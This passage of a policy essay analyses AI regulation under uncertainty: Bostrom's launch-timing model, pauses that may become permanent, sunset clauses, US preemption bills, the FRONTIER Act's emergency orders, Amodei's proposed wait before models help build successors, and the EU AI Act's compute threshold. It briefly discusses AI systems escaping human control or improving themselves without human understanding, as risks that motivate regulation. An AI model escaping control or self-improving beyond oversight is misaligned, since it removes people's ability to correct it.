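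A firm that holds back under such a cap does society no harm on average, because it preserves the chance to stop if bad news arrives. Among the rules that do equally well in the worst case, this is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon halfway through. This is useful for drafting revisable rules, since a cap that moves with the evidence can be loosened next year without breaking a promise. However, the model has a single firm and a regulator who can measure and enforce the level of the technology. A rival abroad would change the calculation, as it did in the illustration.

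*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes the idea of learning by building furthest. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker substitutes. Once it exists, but before it is widely deployed, they can study the system itself and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects safety research to progress very fast for some weeks or months and fairly fast for about a year, with diminishing returns after that. In many of the paper's scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. Where tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the best plan is to adjust the length of the pause to the results, because a fixed delay would be too long for a system that keeps passing and too short for one that keeps failing.

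The plan depends on a laboratory being able to hold a finished AGI without crossing an irreversible threshold. That requires the system to stay contained and its weights to stay secret. If a thief can copy the weights in hours, the pause that is best for research also carries the greatest risk of theft.

Waiting is also worth more if someone spends the time on safety work. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both a cap on the monthly chance of catastrophe and a limit of 12 months on any delay. In Gan's scenario, the final model without protection would pose about 57 times the risk the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. If a laboratory devotes all its computers to this research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total, and development can last at most 30 months. The regulator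 can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

Gan's main policy is to do safety research first and then replay the original development path a fixed number of months late. Because computing power quadruples each year, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the same research schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half. In one version, which assumes the lowest productivity at which Gan's method can keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent at full speed to 8 per cent, while customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. The parameters come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. In this model, the value of a year's delay can vary greatly depending on whether the computers are used for safety work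 or for serving customers.

### What a delay costs

Delay can also have irreversible effects. The economist Charles Kolstad argued in 1996 that the prospect of learning more about climate change can be a reason to spend less on preventing it now, because money spent on cleaner power stations cannot be recovered if warming turns out to be mild. Similarly, a government that built an inspection system for AI laboratories and then found the danger exaggerated could not recover its spending or some years of lost progress, but these losses would be small next to those from irreversibly crossing a dangerous capability threshold.

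The greater harm from waiting is the loss of lives in the meantime. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

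Bostrom then lets safety work reduce the risk over time. People die at a rate m₀ = 1/40 a year before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, the starting risk is P₀, and safety work shrinks the risk at a continuous rate k. The best time to launch is

t = (1/k) × ln[P₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately if that comes out negative. The risk accepted at that moment is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k). A starting risk of 20 per cent gives these results.

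| Share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes | Best delay | Risk accepted at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

The longest delays come when safety progress is moderate, because waiting is pointless when progress is slow and short when it is fast. The starting risk changes how long to wait, but not the risk accepted at launch. In the third row, a world that began at 80 per cent risk would wait about nine years and one that began at 20 per cent about three, and both would launch at 10 per cent.

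These delays are probably too short even within Bostrom's own model. The model gives everybody the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which fits an average of 40 years of remaining life. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are not near death. Using 0.75 per cent instead lengthens the delay in the third row from about three years to between eight and nine, and lowers the accepted risk from 10 per cent to 3 per cent.

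The larger dispute is over whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. On that view, each person would lose about 40 years to extinction but gain 1,360 from success, so a large gamble looks sensible. In the earlier illustration, the loss from a disaster was five times the gain from success. Someone who also counts the people who would otherwise be born would set that ratio far higher and wait far longer for small reductions in risk. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

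### When a pause becomes permanent

The option model assumes that a government that waits can still cross the threshold later. Bostrom doubts that this is always true. A pause that politicians sell as a brief moratorium might "calcify into a de facto permaban", through either a formal decision or repeated extensions. When the launch date arrives, the immediate danger looks larger than it did from a distance, and people postpone the launch again. Even if nobody changes their mind as the date approaches, a new generation may be in charge by then, with its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

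To add this risk to the illustration, let s be the chance that a pause never ends. Waiting with perfect tests is then worth 81 × (1 − s), which is better than crossing now if s is below about one half. If the tests catch only half the unsafe systems, s must be below about 0.29. A moderate risk of permanence therefore does not defeat the case for waiting by itself, but poor tests, a fast rival and a pause that may never end can together make waiting the worse choice, even when any one of them alone would not.

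The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. Bostrom thinks the risk is small when a leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, particularly if it came from a political movement that stigmatized the technology. An international ban with effective inspection carries the greatest risk, because it would stop development in every country and enforcing it could create institutions that are hard to dismantle. A pause can also end badly. If chips and methods keep improving while large training runs are banned, lifting the ban may release several years of progress at once.

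Nuclear power gives some historical support to the worry that stopping a technology can also be irreversible. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that heavy regulation of nuclear plants kept countries on dirtier fuels and probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But governments kept the legal power to reverse course, and the knowledge of how to build reactors survived. A ban lasts only if every later government leaves it in place, while a published model stays available without anyone doing anything. Stopping can be irreversible for the people who die in the meantime, and perhaps politically, but it is seldom irreversible in the way that releasing weights is. The main exception is a halt by one side that allows a rival to take permanent control.

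### The precautionary principle

Lawyers separately developed a similar idea, the *precautionary principle*. The 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development states a mild version, that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Stronger versions forbid a risky activity until whoever wants to do it shows that it is safe.

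Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, criticized the strong version of the precautionary principle in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argued that because almost every policy carries some risk, a principle that forbids risky steps forbids almost everything, including prohibition itself. Sunstein thought people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. Someone frightened of a new drug, for example, may forget the patients who will die without it.

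Sunstein's 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* defended narrower principles. Following Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, it argued that regulators should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open when a harm is irreversible. How much extra should depend on what they expect to learn, how bad the harm would be, and what irreversible losses regulation itself would cause, including money that cannot be recovered. A separate principle calls for particular attention to catastrophic outcomes, even when they are unlikely.

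Some critics think Sunstein defeated a version of the precautionary principle that hardly anybody holds. Noah Sachs's 2011 article *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* treats the strong principle as a default rule about who bears the burden of proof, not a ban on every risk. Drug regulation in the United States already works this way, since a company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The philosopher Daniel Steel answers the charge that the principle leads to paralysis by requiring consistency, so that nobody may use it to justify a precaution that the same standard would rule out. This helps only if regulators can say how strong the evidence must be, and they would have little data for setting that standard for either AI takeover or economic stagnation.

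Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) restricts precaution to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the minimum they can secure anyway, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other choices. In such cases it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Advanced AI plausibly meets the first and third conditions. People differ on the second, because a healthy 25-year-old in a rich country may be content with life as it is, while a dying patient may care enormously about a cure.

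Winter and Bullock reject the strong principle for AI because they think regulation can do more harm than the risk it addresses. They accept that a version that counts costs on both sides could fit their approach. They respond to the argument that even a small chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit by saying that powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, and that authoritarian states would continue the research anyway. Under uncertainty, they prefer the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. But the record behind that rule is one-sided, because a society destroyed by a technology could not look back on it.

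### Two ways to keep options open

In *Radical Optionality: Governing Transformative AI Under Uncertainty*, published at the Institute for Law & AI in April 2026, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the ability to regulate well later. They favour reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, model testing, better security at laboratories and hiring many more experts. The burden on companies would be light. They write that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have amounted to about five companies each sending a government office one email every few months.

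The proposal is "radical" in how much it would spend. If AI may bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, they argue, governments should spend almost without limit on preparing for it, even on measures with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted. They treat rules differently because regulatory regimes are hard to change once adopted. On this view, passing a badly designed law early is itself a choice that is hard to reverse, so governments should protect their freedom to pick the right rule when they know more.

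The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, uses the same reasoning to support a halt. The *Summary* of its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says the world should first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor AI development and shut it down. The world should then probably use the switch to impose a long moratorium, backed by an international agreement. MIRI wants to preserve a world in which nobody has built superintelligence yet, because people there can still decide to build it.

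Both camps want governments to be able to see what laboratories are doing and to act on it, and both say this takes years to set up. Bullock (2026) argues that supporters of strict rules should prefer radical optionality to the status quo even if they think it does not go far enough. The camps disagree over what should happen to the technology in the meantime.

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the person who waits also controls the land, but a government that waits to regulate AI does not control the laboratories, which keep working while it learns. Its position is closer to that of the waiting government in the rival table, with r now standing for the chance that a company crosses the threshold before the government acts. The value of radical optionality therefore depends on how much warning there will be. Winter and Bullock expect governments to act when it becomes clear that they must. MIRI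 replies that nobody can count on a warning before a disaster. In the economic model of AI research discussed earlier, a legislature that needed a year to act had lost its chance by about month 6.

Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list for a good reason: a government could use them to punish critics or entrench itself. But this leaves the fastest way of responding to a sudden danger undeveloped. MIRI's plan could instead be hard to reverse. MIRI thinks an off switch built through international cooperation carries a relatively low risk of authoritarian control, but by Bostrom's account a tightly enforced global halt is the kind most likely to become permanent.

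The argument for keeping options open can also count against a ban on regulation. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing most AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock objected that it would have taken away the states' power to act and put no federal rules in its place. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it probably would not have lifted the ban early if it proved to be a mistake. Although formally temporary, the ban would have lasted for most of the decade in which Winter and Bullock think transformative AI may arrive.

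## Sunset clauses and what happens when they expire

The ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate removed in 2025 had an end date, which its supporters could present as a concession. The value of an end date depends on what people can do before it arrives and what the law allows afterward. Legislatures have written end dates into laws for centuries, so there is a long record to judge them by.

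### Drafting an end date

The drafter of a sunset clause has to choose the expiry date and decide which parts of the law end then, how to treat cases that begin before that date and continue after it, and how the legislature can renew the law.

Choosing an expiry date can be harder than it looks. Congress wrote its 1994 assault weapons ban, which covered certain semi-automatic guns and magazines holding more than ten rounds, to expire after ten years. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits when they share information about hacking threats, and Congress set it to end on 30 September 2025. That is the last day of the federal budget year, when Congress is most likely to be deadlocked over spending.

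The drafter then has to make sure that the provisions that stay in force still work once the others expire. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not do this, because its testing programme ends but the duty to take part in it continues.

Sunset clauses need transitional rules for activity still under way on the expiry date. When Colorado's legislature lets a regulatory agency expire, the agency keeps its powers for another year while it winds up. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. When the section expires, approvals already in force continue until their own end dates, which can be most of a year later.

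The hard case for a prohibition is an act committed between its expiry and its renewal. US prosecutors can pursue breaches that took place before a temporary law expired, but the Constitution forbids Congress to punish an act that was lawful at the time. If Congress had passed the five-year ban, let it lapse in December and renewed it the following August, a developer who trained a model in March would have committed no crime. The renewed law could still forbid the developer to keep or run the model if its drafters included that provision. The 1994 ban instead exempted the guns and magazines that people already owned.

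In the United States, renewing an expiring law normally takes an ordinary bill, which needs the approval of both chambers and the president's signature. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. Opponents can therefore let the law expire by preventing a vote on its renewal. Some statutes guarantee a vote by a set date, which stops opponents from doing this, but supporters still need a majority.

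### Why legislators use them

American legislators have passed temporary laws since the founding. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish certain criticisms of the government, expired in 1801 without a repeal. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen made the modern case for such laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), and much of his argument concerns information. Lawmakers facing a new risk know least when they first vote, and with a temporary law they vote again after seeing how it worked. Such a law is also easier to pass, because opponents concede less, but harder to keep, because supporters have to reassemble a majority every few years.

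In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás sees particular value in sunset clauses for fast-moving technologies and stresses the need to evaluate a law before it expires. Without that evaluation, the legislature reaches the deadline with no new evidence.

Evidence is harder to gather under a ban than under a licensing law, which lets regulators observe what licensed developers build. While a ban on training a class of model holds, nobody has one to study. Researchers can still learn from weaker systems, but if the most useful evidence comes only from building, as in Hanemann's and Bostrom's arguments, legislators voting on renewal may know little more than they did when they passed the ban.

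Each expiry also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the law. Congress created the American tax credit for research spending as a temporary measure in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiring tax breaks let politicians collect contributions from the same beneficiaries again and again. Total contributions need not be higher than under a permanent law, since a company will pay less for two years of a benefit than for a lifetime of it. But if lobbying decides whether a law is renewed, the renewal vote does not test whether the law worked.

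### What happens if nobody votes

From 1689 the English Parliament authorised army discipline through Mutiny Acts that usually lasted about a year. If Parliament did not renew them, the king lost the legal power to court-martial deserters. The US Constitution similarly limits army funding to two years at a time. In both cases the time limit applies to a permission, so if the legislature does nothing, the permission lapses, and the legislature can easily restore it later.

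An end date on a prohibition has the opposite effect, because the act becomes legal if the legislature does nothing. By the formula applied earlier to the five-year ban, a prohibition with a 0.9 probability of being renewed on time at each end date has a 0.66 probability of surviving four renewals. A licensing law with the same odds is just as likely to lapse. When the ban lapses, anyone may train the forbidden model, which may have effects the legislature cannot reverse. When the licensing law lapses, developers have to stop until the legislature votes, and they lose some months of work.

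A little algebra shows when this should decide the drafting. Let θ be the chance that the act is still too dangerous when the deadline comes, a the chance that somebody commits it during a lapse, L the harm if they do, and D the cost of keeping a harmless act illegal until the legislature next takes it up. If the legislature misses the deadline, a default of permission costs θaL on average and a default of prohibition costs (1 − θ)D. Prohibition is the better default when

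aL / D > (1 − θ) / θ

The chance of missing the deadline drops out, because it affects both losses equally. With θ at 0.1 and a at one quarter, the harm has to be more than 36 times the loss from delay. The harm from a system that might escape human control could easily be that large, even though the ban in this example is nine times as likely to be unnecessary as necessary. If the legislature would take decades to return to the subject, as Bostrom fears it might, D grows and the answer can change.

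A practical argument for the same default is that companies that want a licence renewed will remind legislators of the expiry date, while the people a lapsed ban would endanger are scattered and mostly unaware of it.

A sunset clause doesn't help with a permission that somebody needs to use only once. A licence to run a model on the developer's own servers can usefully expire every year, but the expiry of a licence to publish the model's weights changes nothing once they are published.

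### How expiring laws have fared

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause. Each listed regulatory agency would end on a set date unless the legislature reviewed it and voted to keep it. About 36 states had passed similar laws by the early 1980s. Richard Kearney's *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990) found that about a dozen states had since repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took a lot of time and money, the public rarely took part, and most agencies survived.

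Colorado's boxing commission expired in 1977. Promoters held the first Ultimate Fighting Championship in Denver in 1993, partly because no commission existed there to stop them. In 2000, after 23 years without supervision, lawmakers passed a bill creating a new boxing regulator.

Deadlines also give individual politicians something to bargain with. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas held up a bill that would have kept the state's medical board from expiring, to force a special session on property taxes and which bathrooms transgender people could use. The board survived, but for some weeks the licensing of Texas doctors depended on an unrelated dispute.

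The US assault weapons ban is the closest match for an AI prohibition with an end date. The House had passed it by 216 votes to 214, and the ten-year limit was one of the concessions made to pass it. In March 2004, six months before it expired, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it for ten more years. But senators had attached the extension to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, which they then rejected. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban lapsed that September.

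By 2020 the gun industry's trade body estimated that about 20 million AR-15-style and similar rifles had entered circulation since 1990, most of them after the 1994 assault weapons ban lapsed. Other factors, including fear of a new ban, also drove those sales. Still, if Congress re-enacted the 1994 text today, with the same exemption for existing guns, nearly all of those rifles would remain in place. Christopher Koper's 2004 study for the Justice Department found that the ban's effect on gun violence was probably small and perhaps too small to measure, partly because so many older magazines remained on sale. That is a fair argument against renewal, but the ban seems to have lapsed because of procedure rather than evidence.

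Section 702's sunset clause has worked nearly as Gersen hoped. Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and April 2024, the last two times after stopgap extensions. In 2024 the Senate finished voting shortly after the midnight deadline. The renewals forced intelligence agencies to defend the programme in public and gave critics a chance to amend it. A House proposal in 2024 to require warrants for searches of Americans' communications failed in a 212–212 tie. Three other surveillance powers expired in March 2020, and Congress did not renew them. If that was a mistake, Congress can restore them by passing a law, though investigators may have missed something in the meantime.

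The 2015 cybersecurity law had broad support in both parties and in industry, but it expired on the night the government shut down over an unrelated dispute about health insurance subsidies. Congress revived it about six weeks later in the law that reopened the government, at first only until the end of January 2026. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that a long-term renewal was still stuck, in part because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. So even the backing of well-organised companies does not guarantee a vote on time. A legislature can restore legal protection retroactively for the weeks a law was lapsed, but it cannot undo the training of a model during those weeks.

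These cases are well known partly because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often sunset clauses fail. They do show that laws can lapse for reasons unrelated to their merits. Fixed-term arms treaties between states face a similar problem.

### Time limits on overriding state law

Most American argument about end dates for AI rules has concerned *preemption*, in which a federal law blocks state laws on the same subject. After the Senate's 99–1 vote, Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Support for a time limit also continued, and the sponsors of H.R. 5388, a House bill, wrote that preemption of state AI laws should "be time limited" (congress.wiki).

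The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, includes a three-year bar on state laws. The bar covers only laws that specifically target the development of AI models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The default when the bar expires is sound by the test above. State laws already on the books would presumably become enforceable again, because preemption suspends a state law without repealing it.

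The clause could do harm before its three years are up. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged it worse than nothing as written. Bullock expects courts to read the clause broadly enough to cover some state laws on child safety and training data, as well as the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The larger loss would be the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when dangers that now seem speculative may be obvious. States have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. Bullock fears that passing the draft would lock in a framework designed for the AI of 2026, which could happen even though one section has an end date.

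Obernolte introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026, with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, bars states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and approvals, or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases, which partly addresses Bullock's complaint about breadth. But the section has no end date, so Congress would have to pass another law before a state could, for example, require an outside audit that the federal system had left out.

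*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that a Senate bill, also in preparation, would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, so outsiders could not check whether the bill had an end date. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee action was possible before the November elections.

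| Proposal | Reach | How long states would lose their powers |
|---|---|---|
| House version of the freeze, May 2025 | Most state AI laws | 10 years |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Most state AI laws, with more exceptions | 5 years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Until Congress changes the law |
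| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, details unpublished | Unpublished |

Whether the June draft or the July bill (the FRONTIER Act) is better for a state depends on what the state expects to need. A state that wants to require safety audits in 2031 would do better under the June draft, while one that wants to regulate training data in 2028 would do better under the July bill.

### Emergency orders that run out

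The sunsets in Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act apply to prohibitions. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend work on a model, or to stop releasing or using it, if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary first makes a new written finding based on current facts. The Secretary must also lift an order early once its stated conditions are met.

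One good reason to keep orders short is that a power is much harder to abuse if it expires unless an official justifies it again. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock objected that the company got no due process.

But the deadlines can leave the Secretary little time to issue a final order, which is allowed only while a provisional one is in force. If the developer asks for a hearing, the final order also has to wait for the Secretary's ruling, and the provisional order lapses seven days after that ruling or 45 days after the order began, whichever comes first. If a developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day, the ruling could come as late as the fortieth, leaving five days to issue the final order. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the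 bill would forbid a second provisional order on the same facts. It would also forbid every other federal official, including the president, to restrict the model by any other route on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

Renewals pose a similar problem, because a final order needs eight of them to stay in force for two years. If each has a 0.99 probability of going through on time, the order has a 0.92 probability of lasting the two years, and at 0.9 that falls to 0.43. One official with a single task should renew on time more reliably than a divided Congress, although an election may also replace that official.

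A short gap would matter little for most orders, because the model would still be on the company's servers and work on it could stop again. But if an order against publishing weights lapsed, the developer could publish them that day. Drafters could keep the 90-day limit for other restrictions and let an order against publication stand until the Secretary or a court lifted it.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

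One of the five principles for AI legislation that Amodei set out in November 2026 is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Companies already use models for routine research work, such as writing code to filter data. Amodei thinks models may soon be able to build their own successors without human involvement or understanding, and that this would be dangerous. For uses between these two, he proposes that a company that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

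The wait limits how soon each generation of models can help build the next. A 90-day wait allows about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. This changes little when a generation takes many months to build anyway. If AI research sped up until a generation took two weeks, the wait would slow new generations to a small fraction of that pace, at the point when a government would most need the time. But it does not limit how much each generation improves, and older models could keep helping throughout. A company might also avoid the rule by improving its models in small increments, none of them "significantly" better than the last.

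Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait than Amodei recommends. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving future models. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to pressure to keep up with competitors. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and says it may grow longer.

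Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if humanity loses control after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days before that happens. On the same assumptions, the wait Amodei wants Congress to impose would add between 12 and 18 months, enough time to pass a law if lawmakers are ready to use it. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop building these models altogether, whatever its competitors do. Amodei regards a general halt as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

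The proposed wait is a prohibition with a 90-day sunset. If the agency has not acted by day 91, the company may use the model, whether the agency found it safe or had not finished testing it. A fixed date still lets the company plan, avoids the need to agree in advance on a test for safety, and prevents officials from making the prohibition permanent by withholding approval.

A stop that ends only when somebody shows that a condition is met protects against unfinished testing, but it depends on the quality of the test and may never end. Anthropic was using several kinds of stop at once in late 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved. It had also moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage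 of training, for its next generation from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

| Stop | When it ends | If nobody decides anything |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it | The model may help build its successor |
| Anthropic's own wait | After 14 days | The model may help build its successor |
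| Anthropic's pause on general releases | When its misuse detection is good enough | The pause continues |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | In January or when the company is satisfied, whichever is later | The delay continues |
| FRONTIER Act final order | After 90 days or when its conditions are met, whichever is earlier | The order lapses |

The last two rows both combine a date with a condition. One ends the restriction at whichever comes first, which protects the developer from a slow or hostile regulator. The other ends it at whichever comes later, so that a slow regulator doesn't leave everyone else unprotected. For research use of a new model, a law could require a wait of at least 90 days that continues until the agency approves. To prevent agency neglect from making the wait permanent, the law could let the company ask a court to order a decision by a fixed date. The court would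 not have to judge the model's safety itself. Anthropic's pretraining delay already uses the safer, later-of-the-two rule, but the company alone decides whether the condition is met, and it can change or drop the whole arrangement at any time.

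## Reviews and amendments that must keep pace with capabilities

A rule can remain in force but stop working if its definitions don't keep up with the technology. The EU expected this problem and wrote procedures for review and amendment into its AI Act.

### Who can change the EU's threshold

The Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". These companies must test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The 10²⁵ FLOP presumption, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, determines which models these duties cover.

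The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change that figure by a *delegated act*. Such an act amends less essential parts of a law, using a power that the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) have given the Commission. Most other changes to the AI Act need a new law. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts, but only "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art.

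Under Article 97, the power to adopt delegated acts runs for five years from 1 August 2024, then renews for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme, by contrast, would end if nobody acted. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, but delegated acts already in force would remain valid.

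Article 112 of the EU AI Act sets a yearly review of two lists, the banned practices and the high-risk uses (European Commission, *Article 112*). The Future of Life Institute gives the dates for the less frequent reviews.

| Subject | How often the Commission must review it | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices and high-risk uses | Every year | Within the Act's first year |
| Transparency duties, supervision and new categories of high-risk use | Every four years | 2 August 2028 |
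| The whole Act | Every four years | 2 August 2029 |
| The 10²⁵ threshold | "When necessary" | No date |

The number most exposed to technical change therefore has no review date of its own. The first scheduled review certain to cover it is due in August 2029, five years after the Act entered into force.

### How long one change takes

Suppose the Commission decided on 1 January 2027 to move the threshold. Its staff would draft the act and consult experts from the member states, and the Commission would normally publish the draft for four weeks of comment. It would then adopt the act in all the EU's official languages and send it to Parliament and the Council.

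The European Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that by another three. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, keeps these periods. A delegated act can take effect before the period ends only if both tell the Commission that they will not object. They can't edit the act, so if either objects, the Commission has to start again.

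| Step | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and consulting national experts | 2 months | 6 months |
| Public comment and revisions | 1 month | 2 months |
| Translation and adoption | 1 month | 2 months |
| Scrutiny by Parliament and the Council | 3 months | 6 months |
| Publication and entry into force | A few days | 1 month |
| Total | About 7 months | About 17 months |

Only the scrutiny period comes from the Act. The other periods are estimates, and a determined Commission might finish a few weeks sooner. On these figures, the new threshold would start to apply between August 2027 and June 2028, not counting the time the Commission took to decide that a change was necessary.

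The Act has no fast track, but other EU laws do. For example, a 2013 regulation on food for infants and medical patients lets the Commission put an urgent delegated act into force at once, and Parliament or the Council can cancel it afterwards. Using the same procedure for the compute threshold would let changes take effect without first waiting three to six months for scrutiny.

### A threshold nobody has moved

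The Commission had the power to update the threshold and, by most accounts, a reason to do so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September. France and Germany wanted a higher figure, to spare their own firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. Nine months later the Commission still had not committed to a change, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. In September 2026 the figure in Article 51 was still 10²⁵.

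A threshold can become too low or too high over time, depending on its purpose. If it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, it should rise as training runs grow. Epoch AI has estimated that the largest runs grow four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold, a threshold set at 10²⁵ in August 2024 should have reached 1.6 × 10²⁶ by August 2026. If it is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of ability, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. At the eight-month halving rate, it should have dropped to 1.25 × 10²⁴ by the same date. The two updated thresholds differ by a factor of 128, and the actual threshold is too low for the first purpose and too high for the second.

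The wording of the Act favours raising the 10²⁵ threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the models it is meant to capture as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as models improve. But a model that could help somebody make a weapon in 2024 does not become harmless because a better one appears in 2026. The best argument for a higher threshold is that such a model's marginal risk may have shrunk if equally capable models are already free to download. That is plausible for many of the models now passing 10²⁵, but less so if regulators never examined the earlier ones closely enough to know what they could do.

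The Act has two ways to correct for a bad threshold one model at a time. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model lacks the most advanced capabilities. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model exceeded the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

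Designation works well enough for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but it often comes too late for one whose weights the developer has published. A company that expects to pass the compute threshold must tell the Commission within two weeks of knowing it will, which can be while the model is still in training. A company below the threshold has no such duty, so the Commission may learn what its model can do only when everybody else does.

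### The amendment that did happen

The threshold stayed the same while the EU amended the Act for a different purpose. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November, proposed simplifying the Act and postponing part of it. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal and six days before the main duties for high-risk AI were due to start.

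The Omnibus took eight months, about as long as a delegated act takes in the quick case, even though it had to go through the EU's full legislative procedure. The deadline explains much of the speed. If legislators had done nothing, companies selling AI for uses such as hiring and credit scoring would have faced the new duties on 2 August. Those companies had a strong reason to press for a vote, and nobody has as strong a reason to press for one on the compute threshold.

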